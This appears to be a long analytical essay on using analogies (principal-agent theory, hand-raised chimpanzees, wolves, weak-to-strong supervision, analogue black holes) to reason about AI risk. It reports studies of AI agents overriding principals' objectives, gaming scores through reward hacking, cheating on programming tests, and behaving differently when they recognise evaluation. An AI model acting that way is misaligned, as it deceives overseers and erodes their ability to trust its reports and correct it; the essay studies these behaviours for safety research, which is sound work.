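Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and some come to seek influence, until people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the large literature on agency problems does not support such an outcome. Researchers have found many things that make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate, but not greater intelligence. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents and still produce modest rents. Hanson expects rents and losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, and he thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different needs to argue for it.

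He asks us to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs help running a kingdom, and writes that it isn't obvious the child would be worse off with cleverer advisers. There are historical examples on both sides. Louis XIV became king of France at four, and his chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, made a vast fortune in office, but Louis went on to rule for himself for more than fifty years. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483, and within three months his uncle and protector had taken the throne. Mazarin's fortune was something like an agency rent. Edward's loss was of a different kind, and it depended more on who could stop his uncle than on how clever his uncle was.

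Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, reviewed the literature and put the dispute to Christiano. He answered that his scenario doesn't need unusually high rents. He said AI systems could earn ordinary rents, grow rich, and later come into conflict with people. Principal-agent models measure how much an agent can earn from a task, not what it does with its earnings, so they provide little evidence for or against his scenario.

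Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the agent is more capable than the principal. They consulted several contract theorists but found only two papers in which the principal's rationality was more limited than the agent's. There may be more, since they didn't describe their search in enough detail for others to repeat it. Economists had a good reason to neglect such cases, because they usually study a sophisticated firm dealing with a less sophisticated worker or customer. The perfectly rational agents in Hanson's literature mostly face principals who are just as rational and know every action the agent could take.

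That last assumption excludes the accident that many alignment researchers fear. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an example, loosely based on one of Stuart Russell's, in which an AI system controls the climate. Garrett replied that a principal might reward the system for reducing carbon dioxide, believing that the only way to do so is to capture and store it. If another chemical reaction would also reduce it but would indirectly kill everyone, the principal has given the system an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett thought economists might pay this case little attention because the conclusion is so immediate, so their silence is weak evidence that such an accident won't happen.

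Hanson has replied that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have reason to model this unawareness if it explained much. This is a fair point about ordinary firms, but an employer can usually respond to an unpleasant surprise by dismissing the agent and writing a better contract. We can learn little from such surprises about one that would kill everyone.

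People disagree about enforcement partly because "contract" can refer to two things in the analogy. One is the reward function, which training enforces automatically. The other is an agreement with a system already in use, which someone can enforce only if they are able to punish or stop that system. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, argued that Hanson's case depends on institutions strong enough to do this. Carlier and Davidson think people would promptly stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. That seems too optimistic if a system behaves well only while it can be stopped, or if a company fears losing business to rivals that keep using their AI systems.

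They do think new agency models could help estimate the rents AI systems might earn, in computing power instead of wages. Harder tasks are more difficult to monitor, which raises rents. Developers can copy AI systems cheaply, and competition between agents lowers rents. But a principal gains little by choosing among a thousand copies with the same flaw.

### Putting the predictions to AI agents

Experiments can now replace some of this argument. A comment under Hanson's post describes one of the first, a 2023 study in which Phelps and Ranson gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task. Agents based on both models overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way when the experimenters changed who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. This differs from the human case, where an agent's contract would not normally compete with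 training by someone else.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested a prediction from Holmström's theory of teams, which is that an agent will neglect useful work if it bears the cost and others get most of the benefit. An AI agent can answer a question of its own and earn 0.35, or pay a fee k to find out which option is dangerous for its partner. In the controlled version of the game, finding out guarantees success worth 1 to the pair, and the agent receives a share α. A selfish agent should therefore help only if:

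α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.10, the boundary is 0.45. An agent with a share of 0.40 would lose 0.05 by helping, although the pair would gain 0.55 in total.

Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine fees. The share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to help in more than half of cases differed from the prediction by 0.013 on average. The average difference was 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Sol never helped when its share was just below the boundary and always helped when it was just above.

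Other results don't fit a selfish agent. When helping would leave them worse off, Fable 5 still helped in 97.9% of decisions and Opus 4.8 in 46.3%, though both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. Opus helped only 14.8% of the time just below the break-even point, so it must have helped more often when its share was lower still, the opposite of what self-interest would produce. In some of their stated reasons, the models acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the partner. That priority seems to be one of the unwritten terms Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe.

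However, Fable's rate of helping fell from 55.6% with no fee to 5.6% with a fee of 0.15 in the full game, where its partner was another AI agent instead of a script. Coordinated helping still had a net benefit at that fee, so it would be rash to call Fable generous. A mapping that assigns "the AI system" one fixed set of motives would get at least one of these results wrong.

Malenfant also used a program that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which it paid to find out the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Like the teacher who prepares pupils for the test, the model had improved at what the score measured without getting better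 at the work the score was supposed to encourage.

Another study examines hold-up, which occurs when one party invests in a deal and the other then demands better terms because the investment is worth little elsewhere. Parties who expect this may not invest. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports 1,440 one-off games, which combine 96 scenarios, five sets of contract rules and three pairings of agents. It found that giving a party an option did not prevent hold-up when the parties could renegotiate the option. Most outcomes were the same in every game played under the same conditions, so the results provide much less evidence than 1,440 independent games would.

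The researchers also checked whether the agents were working out the theoretical solution or following a simple rule, such as adapting the product whenever one number exceeded another. This matters because two systems can make the same choice for different reasons and then choose differently when the numbers change. In the main games the agents had instructions to maximise profit, and Malenfant's models received their payoffs in writing. Such experiments can show how well a model pursues an interest someone has assigned it. It would take a different kind of test to show whether a model has interests that nobody assigned, which is what most worries people who compare AI to a disloyal employee.

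## From a stated relation to a prediction

Malenfant could test the theory of teams on AI agents because the theory gives the exact share at which a selfish agent should begin to help. Comparisons with animals give no such figure, and the people who make them rarely say what would show the comparison to be wrong. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* reduces an argument from analogy to three lines: B leads to C, A is like B, so A leads to C. "Like" here means sufficiently similar in the relevant ways, and most disputes are about whether A and B are.

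A mapping statement spells out the similarity that the argument needs. It contains:

- the correspondences between the source and the target
- the relation that the speaker expects to carry over
- the cause that makes this relation hold in the source
- the known differences
- the open items, which nobody has settled yet
- the range of systems that the claim covers
- the result that would count against it

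The prediction has to state the cause, or nobody can tell which differences matter. It also has to state the range of cases it covers, because otherwise a speaker can cite a chess program when it behaves as expected and dismiss it as irrelevant when it doesn't. The result has to be something a researcher could observe, as in Franklin's proposed experiment on points and lightning. "AI turns out to be safe" doesn't qualify, because people would never agree on when it had happened.

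*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of naming such a result. The OpenAI researchers wanted to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ordinary use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misconduct before they looked at the outcomes. They had also registered the hypothesis that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The forecasts were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds but not on average, so the researchers reported no support for the hypothesis.

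### The chimpanzee and the retriever

Ajeya Cotra compared AI to a hand-raised animal in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. She had heard the comparison on an art podcast. People raise a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee and try to steer it in the right direction, but however well they do this, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. The correspondences are almost the same for both animals:

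| Hand-raised chimpanzee | Golden retriever | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The infant | The puppy | The model early in training |
| The family | The family | The developer |
| Food, company and correction | Food, company and correction | Training that rewards good conduct |
| Mostly gentle while small | Mostly gentle while small | Behaves well while developers can catch and correct it |
| Grows strong enough to hurt people | Grows strong enough to hurt people | Becomes able to do harm before anyone can stop it |
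| Inherits the dispositions of a wild species | Inherits the dispositions of a breed that people chose to live with | ? |

The rest of each statement might look like this:

| | Chimpanzee | Retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Relation claimed | Good conduct under rearing does not reliably last once the animal is strong enough to do otherwise | Good conduct under rearing lasts once the animal is strong enough to do otherwise |
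| Cause in the source | Rearing leaves wild impulses in place, and only weakness kept them in check | Breeding removed most of the dangerous impulses, and rearing deals with the rest |
| Known differences | A chimpanzee grows strong with age, while a model grows capable through training, which can shape its conduct at the same time | Breeding took thousands of years, and a retriever never becomes stronger than the whole household |
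| Open items | What corresponds to inherited dispositions; whether a model could hide an impulse that a chimpanzee would show | What corresponds to inherited dispositions; whether training selects for good conduct or only for the appearance of it |
| Range | Language models that developers have trained to behave well and that can often recognise a test | The same |
| Prediction | These models misbehave more often when they see no sign of a test | They misbehave about equally often either way |
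| Would count against it | No increase, in models from several developers | A clear increase, in models from several developers |

Both speakers expect good conduct early on but disagree about whether it will last, so a model's good record in training doesn't favor either view. Cotra described the same disagreement. Some people, she said, think of training as raising a child who sometimes sneaks sweets but usually gets caught. The child comes to value honesty and keeps that value as a "vestige of its history", even when lying would be easy.

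A child is a fairer analogy to set against the chimpanzee than a retriever is, because grown children can overpower or defraud their elderly parents, and most don't. A retriever can injure someone badly but never escapes its owners' control, so its good conduct has not been tested in the same way.

The question mark in the first table is a serious gap. *Nature < Nurture for AIs* proposes that an AI's "nature" is its transistors, gradient descent and the transformer (the network design behind most language models), and that its "nurture" is its training data and procedure. It argues that nurture matters more once an AI is capable enough. If so, it is hard to see where a wild impulse would come from. But we could also count everything a model learns from predicting human text as its nature, and only the later training in good conduct as its rearing. The impulses that survive rearing would then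 be largely human, and the chimpanzee would be a misleading guide to what an AI wants, though not necessarily to whether training removes those wants.

### Checking the source

Cotra said that a home-raised chimpanzee got scared one day and killed the person who was like its parent. But in the best-known attack, in February 2009, a 14-year-old pet chimpanzee named Travis maimed Charla Nash, a friend of his owner, Sandra Herold. The American Scholar's *Cute Primate Tricks?* repeats a newspaper's description of Herold as raising him "almost as one of her own children". Herold tried to stop the attack and survived with injuries.

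The attack supports Cotra's point nearly as well as it would have if Travis had killed a parent rather than maimed a friend. Other details make the case harder to interpret. According to Scientific American's *Why would a chimpanzee attack a human?*, Travis reportedly had Lyme disease, and Herold claimed to have given him tea laced with the sedative Xanax that day. There were also reports that he might have bitten another woman in 1996 and that animal control had warned Herold about him. If these reports are true, there were warning signs before the attack.

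The primatologist Frans de Waal told the magazine that captive chimpanzees commonly attack people, usually by biting fingers through the bars of a cage. He said that wild chimpanzees fear humans, but captive ones have learned that they are stronger. This is close to the cause that the chimpanzee statement needs. He also said that chimpanzees more often attack people they don't know well, so familiarity seems to offer some protection.

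Nobody in this discussion has counted the pet chimpanzees that never hurt anyone. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because many owners give their chimpanzees up when the animals are about ten. *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees* (Freeman and Ross, 2014) describes pets that eat at the table and wear clothes until they become too large and dangerous to keep.

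Freeman and Ross spent 1,385 hours watching 60 chimpanzees in zoos and sanctuaries, including 36 former pets and performers. Those that had spent their first four years mostly with people groomed others for 2.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those that had grown up mostly with other chimpanzees. Rearing therefore seems to have lasting effects, though an owner would not have wanted this one. There was no significant difference in aggression, but this is weak evidence about how safe a pet chimpanzee would be, because only six of the animals had grown up mostly with people, the observers recorded almost no aggression in any group, and the animals were by then living with other chimpanzees rather than with a human family.

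The effects of rearing and inheritance are hard to separate in chimpanzees, because nobody has bred a domesticated kind to compare them with. Wolves and dogs allow that comparison. For *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation* (2022), Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues hand-raised ten wolves and twelve sled dogs under the same conditions from the age of ten days. At 23 weeks, each animal spent seven two-minute episodes in a room while a woman who had raised it and a stranger came and went. Wolves and dogs distinguished the two women equally well and showed similar attachment to the familiar one. The wolves showed more stress than the dogs, but they were less stressed when the familiar woman was there than when she was not.

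Earlier results had conflicted. A 2005 study found that hand-raised wolves did not distinguish a familiar person from a stranger at 16 weeks. *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* (Ujfalussy, Kurys et al., 2017) found that hand-raised wolves treated familiar and unfamiliar people differently. *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler* (Lenkei, Újváry et al., 2020) found that adult wolves can have a bond with their handler. The wolves became more stressed when their handler left than when a stranger did.

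These studies are good evidence that animals of a wild species can become attached to the people who raise them. They are much weaker evidence about the relation in dispute, which concerns restraint. Hansen Wheat and colleagues never trained or disciplined their animals, so there was no way to test whether taught good conduct lasts.

People can also know wolves well and still be in danger from them. In June 2012, wolves killed a keeper at Kolmården, a Swedish wildlife park. EAP Magazin's *Wildlife Park Kolmården / Sweden* (2012) described her as experienced and familiar with the eight animals, which visitors had been able to approach closely. The park's managers first said the attack came without warning. The Local's *Wolves were aggressive prior to fatal attack* (2012) then revealed that a keeper had described the wolves encircling her in a report from the previous year. If AI resembles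 these animals in this respect too, developers should take small incidents very seriously.

Both claims about the source seem roughly right. Adult chimpanzees are dangerous to live with, and retrievers rarely are. However, the wolf studies suggest that a retriever's safety is due in large part to breeding, since wolves reared by people can become attached to them without becoming good pets. Anyone who relies on the retriever analogy therefore has to claim that training can make an AI safe in the way that breeding helped make retrievers safe.

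Barnett makes a claim like this in reply to a reader who objected that people have domesticated only a tiny minority of species. He says that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good conduct, whereas gradient descent selects AI systems for it. This strengthens his comparison, as long as developers can tell good conduct from a convincing imitation.

### A test with existing models

No responsible laboratory would let a model become powerful enough to defy its developers just to observe its behavior. The nearest substitute is a model that detects no sign of a test, because it has less reason to expect to be caught. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

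*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several relevant experiments. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. This fits the chimpanzee statement, but tests tend to involve unusual, high-stakes requests, which might also make a conscientious model more careful. Schoen and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by inserting remarks about being tested into a model's written reasoning, or removing them. This changed the rate of covert actions, which is better evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) altered models' internal signals of being in a test, and the size and even the direction of the effects varied between models.

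Such findings are hard to compare. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that reports on the subject use different measures, and often examine either a model's internal representations of being tested or what it says and does about it. One can occur without the other. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined openly available models and concluded that detecting a test is only weakly connected to behaving differently in it, though its detailed analysis of behavior covered only one model.

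Some models behave better when they recognise a test, others hardly change, and a few may get worse, which neither statement led us to expect. Both statements depend on the assumption that AI systems share the same disposition, and that now looks doubtful. It would be better to limit the claim to models trained in a particular way and explain why that training should make good behaviour last or fail.

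These experiments also test only one version of the relation in the chimpanzee analogy. If captive chimpanzees attack because they know they are stronger, the analogous model misbehaves when it has an opportunity. If they attack because something frightens them, the analogous model misbehaves when it meets an unfamiliar input, whether or not anyone is watching. Travis attacked while his owner was present, which fits the fright explanation. A speaker who means that version should test models on unfamiliar inputs instead.

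Cotra suggested an experiment that comes closer to testing the disputed relation. Researchers would start with a model that is less capable than its human overseer, then let it become more capable in some respect. In one version, the overseer would catch all misconduct early on. In others, the overseer would miss one case in 10,000, or one in 100. The experiment would show whether good conduct continues after the overseer loses the advantage, and how careful the early rearing has to be. Researchers would have to use small models in place of dangerous ones.

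### How much one result should change anyone's mind

Suppose both sides agree on the following result before anyone runs the experiment: in at least seven out of ten models, misconduct is clearly more common when the model shows no sign of recognising a test. Someone who accepts the chimpanzee statement gives this a probability of 0.7, and someone who accepts the retriever statement gives it 0.4. The second figure isn't close to zero because tests may affect conduct for innocent reasons. If researchers then observe the result, the odds in favour of the chimpanzee change as follows:

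new odds = old odds × 0.7 / 0.4 = old odds × 1.75

Either outcome would be only modest evidence. If we treat the two statements as the only candidates and the result appears, a reader who started at 50% for the chimpanzee would move to about 64%, and one who started at 20% would move to about 30%. If the result does not appear, the odds are multiplied by 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5, so the first reader would fall to about 33% and the second to about 11%.

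Three independent results of the same strength would multiply the odds by 1.75³, or about 5.4. But studies that share models and test questions are not independent, so their combined effect would be smaller.

The calculation also shows why good conduct in training is poor evidence in this dispute. If both sides give it a probability of 0.95, observing it leaves the odds unchanged. Cotra gives the example of a model that cheats on a programming task by writing code that passes only the specific tests it will face. After its developers penalise this, they see no more cheating. They would see the same improvement whether the model had become more honest or had learned to cheat only where nobody checks.

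The figures 0.7 and 0.4 are invented, and real advocates would have to defend theirs. Stating such figures before an expensive experiment is still useful, because if one side says 0.55 and the other 0.50, the experiment would hardly affect their disagreement, and they should look for a different one.

### What a failed prediction can refute

Now suppose that models from several developers behave equally well whether or not they show signs of recognising a test. The chimpanzee prediction has failed. The relation may not carry over to these models, but another assumption behind the prediction could be wrong instead. As the physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906, an experiment tests a group of assumptions together, so a failed prediction does not show which one is wrong.

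The claim about the source may be wrong. Perhaps most home-raised chimpanzees are safer than their reputation, and the notorious attacks involved sick or drugged animals. No experiment on AI can establish that, so someone would have to check the animal records. Even if the claim about chimpanzees is false, an AI's good conduct might still break down for some other reason.

A correspondence may also be wrong. A model that thinks nobody is watching still can't overpower its developers, so it may be a poor counterpart for an adult chimpanzee. A defender who argues this should propose a better counterpart, such as a model that controls the computers it runs on, and explain how researchers could study it safely.

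The choice of test system can also be the problem, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are labels for the kinds of data in a program, only when it thinks it is being tested. The type hints then show when the model has silently treated a task as a test.

Silent recognition can hide a real difference. Imagine that a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If half of the cases that researchers record as "no sign of recognition" are really silent recognition, the misconduct rate they observe in that group is:

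0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%

The difference shrinks from eight percentage points to four, and a small study could easily miss it.

The opposite mistake is to discard every test that a model recognises. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some high-stakes tasks will make a model suspect a test even in real use. Its behaviour in a test of such a task is still a reasonable guide to how it would behave in real use. In other cases, the model's awareness of being tested is a severe problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

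Researchers can sometimes find the faulty assumption by changing one thing at a time. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would commit a kind of misconduct they call calculator hacking 1.7 times in every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2. The error could have come from differences between the old and new conversations or between the simulated and real settings. To remove the first difference, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulated setting. The largest errors mostly remained, so the setting was the main cause. Without that problem, their worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

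### Redrawing the mapping

A defender of the chimpanzee analogy can always answer a failed prediction by changing the stated relation, for example by saying that today's models are still infants or that they have learned to hide their impulses. A critic may reasonably ask what was gained by stating the relation at all.

Changing a mapping is often the right response. The physicists who gave up one item of the billiard-ball model of gases were right to keep the rest, because their explanation of the failure had consequences they could check. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called a series of revisions progressive if it leads to new predictions, some of which succeed, and degenerating if it only accounts for already known results.

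A written statement lets readers see which kind of revision was made. The defender should keep the old version, date the new one and name a new result that would count against it. The result that prompted the change can't also count as support for the new version. "Today's models are infants" is acceptable if the defender says what capability marks an adult. Otherwise, the defender could give the same reply after every failure.

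Defenders of the retriever analogy must meet the same standard. If models do misbehave when they see no sign of a test, a defender can say that the developers reared them badly, just as some owners produce vicious dogs. That may be true, but the defender would have to describe good rearing before seeing how the next models behave.

Allowing for every outcome in advance also weakens the support that a successful prediction can give. Suppose a defender of the chimpanzee analogy allows that models may hide their impulses even when nobody seems to be watching. The defender must then lower the probability of open misconduct, perhaps from 0.7 to 0.5. If the misconduct appears, it multiplies the odds by only 0.5 / 0.4, or 1.25. To gain more support from a successful prediction, the defender has to accept a greater loss of support if it fails.

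After enough revisions, the comparison may no longer describe a real chimpanzee. Travis is not evidence for a chimpanzee that recognises safety inspections, behaves perfectly during them and waits years for its chance, because no known chimpanzee has done this.

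## Weak models supervising strong ones

Researchers can sometimes build the source of an analogy themselves, which lets them make it more like the AI system they want to understand. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, studies how people could train a system whose work they can no longer judge. If such a system wrote a million lines of complicated code, its overseers might be unable to tell whether the code did what they had asked or was safe to run. The researchers had no such system to experiment on, so they had weak language models train stronger ones. The paper also lists the ways this experiment differs from the problem they cared about.

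### The mapping

The weak model plays the part of a teacher and the strong model is its student. In Hesse's terms, the mapping looks like this:

| Experiment (source) | Future problem (target) | Group |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher knows less than the student | People know less than the system | Positive, by assumption |
| The teacher labels examples, some of them wrongly | People judge the system's work, sometimes wrongly | Positive |
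| The student has learned from a huge amount of text before it sees the labels | The system has learned a great deal before people judge its work | Positive, if developers still build systems this way |
| The student is not very good at predicting the teacher's errors | The system may predict people's errors very well | Negative, probably |
| People have already written about most of the tasks | Some of the system's knowledge may appear in no human writing | Negative, probably |
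| The researchers have the correct answers | Nobody may have them | Negative |
| The student does better than its teacher | ? | Neutral, and the hypothetical analogy |

Training rewards a student for reproducing all of its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, so it needs explaining why a student would ever do better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already understands the task from its earlier training, and the labels only have to indicate which part of that knowledge people want it to use. For the analogy to hold, the same causal relation has to exist when people supervise superhuman systems.

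The paper thus contains most of a mapping statement. Burns and colleagues also come close to naming a result that would count against the analogy when they propose having third-grade children supervise the strongest available models, to check that the results resemble those with weak models as teachers.

### Performance gap recovered

The experiment has three steps. The researchers train a small model on correct answers and have it label new examples. They train a large model on those labels. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which gives a ceiling for comparison. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

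PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

In one of their smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of the pictures right. A stronger network reached 74.9% when it learned from correct labels and 64.2% when it learned from AlexNet's labels, so:

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42%

A second student had a ceiling of 63.7% and reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels. Its PGR was about 58%, although it got more pictures wrong than the first student. PGR compares each student with its own ceiling, so a high PGR does not show that the student is accurate enough to rely on.

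### The results in 2023

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. The amount of computation used in their initial training varied by up to a factor of ten million.

| Task | PGR with plain training on the teacher's labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even for very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
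| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the weakest teachers, and sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student on the replies themselves, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The reward for confidence works by changing the answer that the student learns to give:

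new label = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 20% chance of being true, the student thinks it is true, and α is 0.75, the value used for the largest students. The new label is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so training favours the student's view. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree. The method also counts exactly half of the student's answers in each batch as "true", because the researchers balanced their benchmarks that way. Someone looking for a few malicious programs among many harmless ones would have to estimate the proportion of malicious ones from an unreliable teacher.

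The chess results show a weakness in PGR. Some students with very weak teachers played worse than the same model did before it saw any puzzles. Their PGR could still be positive, because it measures improvement over the teacher's score, not over the student's original performance.

The third task is the closest to how developers train chatbots, and it had the worst results. It is also an odd test of whether a student can surpass people, because the correct answers are human raters' preferences and a perfect score would mean the student had learned to predict them.

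A reader of OpenAI's public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), could easily miss these differences between tasks. The announcement says that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", whereas the paper's summary limits that result to language benchmarks.

### When the student can predict its teacher's errors

Burns and colleagues name two main differences between their experiment and the real problem. The first, which they call imitation saliency, is that future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Suppose people label a popular misconception as true. A system that predicts what a person would say matches that label and every other one, while a system that answers truthfully is penalized wherever the labels are wrong. Training may therefore favour the system that repeats people's mistakes.

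The experiment may understate this danger. The students' initial training did not specifically teach them to imitate small language models. Even after training on their teachers' labels, the larger students agreed with the teachers' errors less often than smaller students did. The encouraging results might therefore depend on the students being poor at imitation, a weakness that a superhuman system would not share.

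In one of several tests of this, Burns and colleagues gave a simple classifier all of its teacher's features plus others, so that it could reproduce the teacher exactly. It did little better than the teacher. They then replaced the teacher's errors with the same number of random ones, and the classifier became much more accurate than its labels. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so they tend to cancel out over many examples.

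A second test compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different questions, such as the longest ones or those hardest for the strong model. PGR varied greatly between them, so a teacher's error rate is not enough to predict what a student will learn.

The most extreme test added the teacher's verdict to every question, with the words "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the reward for confidence. The main result can therefore disappear when imitation is easy enough. These figures don't predict what would happen with human overseers, because no real overseer's judgement would be so easy to infer from the question.

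### When people have already written the answers down

The second difference is pretraining leakage. Many benchmark tasks resemble material in the models' training text. Simple science questions, for example, often appear online with good answers. Weak labels may have worked because the students had often seen people do the same task well. A superhuman system might acquire its most important knowledge by trial and error, without any written examples of people using it. Eliciting that knowledge with human labels could be much harder.

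The AlexNet experiment tested this possibility. The students had learned only from unlabeled pictures, so they had never seen anyone classify an image. They still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap, which shows that a student can surpass its teacher without this kind of leakage. However, the type of object in a photograph is a conspicuous pattern in the picture itself, while whether a program faithfully carries out its user's intentions may be much less conspicuous in what a model learns by itself.

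In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues later built test questions that a model could not answer simply by remembering its training text. This removes the crudest form of leakage, but their models had still read a great deal of human writing on the subjects of the questions, which were mathematics, programming and good advice.

### What later experiments found

The basic effect has held in new settings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) had strong models learn from weak models' attempts at interactive tasks, where a model must take many steps. The students consistently outperformed their teachers. One student, whose training combined the best parts of several weak attempts, also outperformed a strong model that had ordinary supervised training. Measured against that model, its PGR would be above 100%. The "ceiling" is therefore only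 the best result of one training method, and a strong model may know more than that result shows.

Other work supports the worry about imitation. Burns and colleagues found that when a student was far stronger than its teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes, from theory and experiments, that developers should avoid training the student for too long, but they also need to know when to stop. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but Burns and colleagues found that moment by checking the correct answers. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, within its mathematical framework, brief training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, meaning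 one that approaches the truth as data accumulates. If the framework describes real models, collecting more labels from the same flawed teacher would not solve the problem.

Evidence conflicts on whether the right concept is prominent enough in a strong model for people to elicit it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet using only labels the model had generated itself. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

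In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests of unsupervised elicitation methods are too easy, because nothing in the data stands out more than the truth. They used political statements that varied independently in accuracy and leaning. When they asked about accuracy, most methods picked up the leaning instead. Methods also did worse when the researchers used mostly correct examples for training, or included questions with no factual answer. No method was reliable on any of these problems.

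Canavan and colleagues tested methods that use no labels, or labels only for easy questions, so their results are evidence about the proposed cause but not direct evidence about weak teachers. They also used models from 2024. Even so, "what people of a certain political leaning say" is the sort of feature a system might learn from human overseers instead of the truth.

Wen and colleagues tried to apply the approach to realistic training. Two of them spent seven days adjusting earlier methods for a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 23% on chat preferences. Nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for 800 hours in total and reached 97%. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and code, while a second idea worked on mathematics but failed on code.

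When the researchers applied one of the agents' ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training data and equipment, the score rose by half a point, which is within the margin of error. The idea was the agents' most effective method according to Anthropic's shorter account, and one of the best, with a PGR of 78%, according to the fuller one. Wen and colleagues explain that Sonnet's preferences between replies, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that their way of asking the model was too crude, and they may be right. But nobody can predict which questions will get which models to reveal what they know, and people supervising a superhuman system would need to predict this.

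The agents also had help that such people would lack. They could submit answers as often as they liked and see their PGR each time. Computing PGR requires the correct answers, which are missing in the real problem.

In a more recent experiment, reported in August 2026, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap in safety scores, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the weak model corresponds to a human researcher who designs the training, not to someone who labels examples. That may be closer to how people would oversee a stronger system. This approach depends on having safety tests that the stronger system can't game.

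### Sound waves and black holes

Philosophers of physics have argued about when a result in a stand-in is evidence about the thing itself. The case they discuss is black holes, which are even less accessible than a superhuman AI. In 1975 the physicist Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes should give off faint radiation. For the black holes astronomers can detect, this radiation would be millions of times colder than the background radiation that fills space, so nobody can measure it.

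In 1981 William Unruh proposed studying sound in a moving fluid instead. If water drains away faster than sound can travel through it, sound can't escape upstream, just as light can't escape from a black hole. The equations for the two cases match. Where one contains the first of these expressions, the other contains the second:

c² − v²  and  c² − 2GM/r

In the first expression, c is the speed of sound and v is the speed of the fluid. In the second, c is the speed of light, G is the gravitational constant, M is the black hole's mass and r is the distance from its centre. Both expressions reach zero at the point of no return, which for a black hole is at r = 2GM/c². In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer reported a sound-based counterpart of Hawking radiation in a cloud of extremely cold atoms.

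Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, uses the standard distinction between internal and external validity. Steinhauer's result is internally valid if he learned something about his cloud of atoms, and externally valid if we can also learn about black holes from it.

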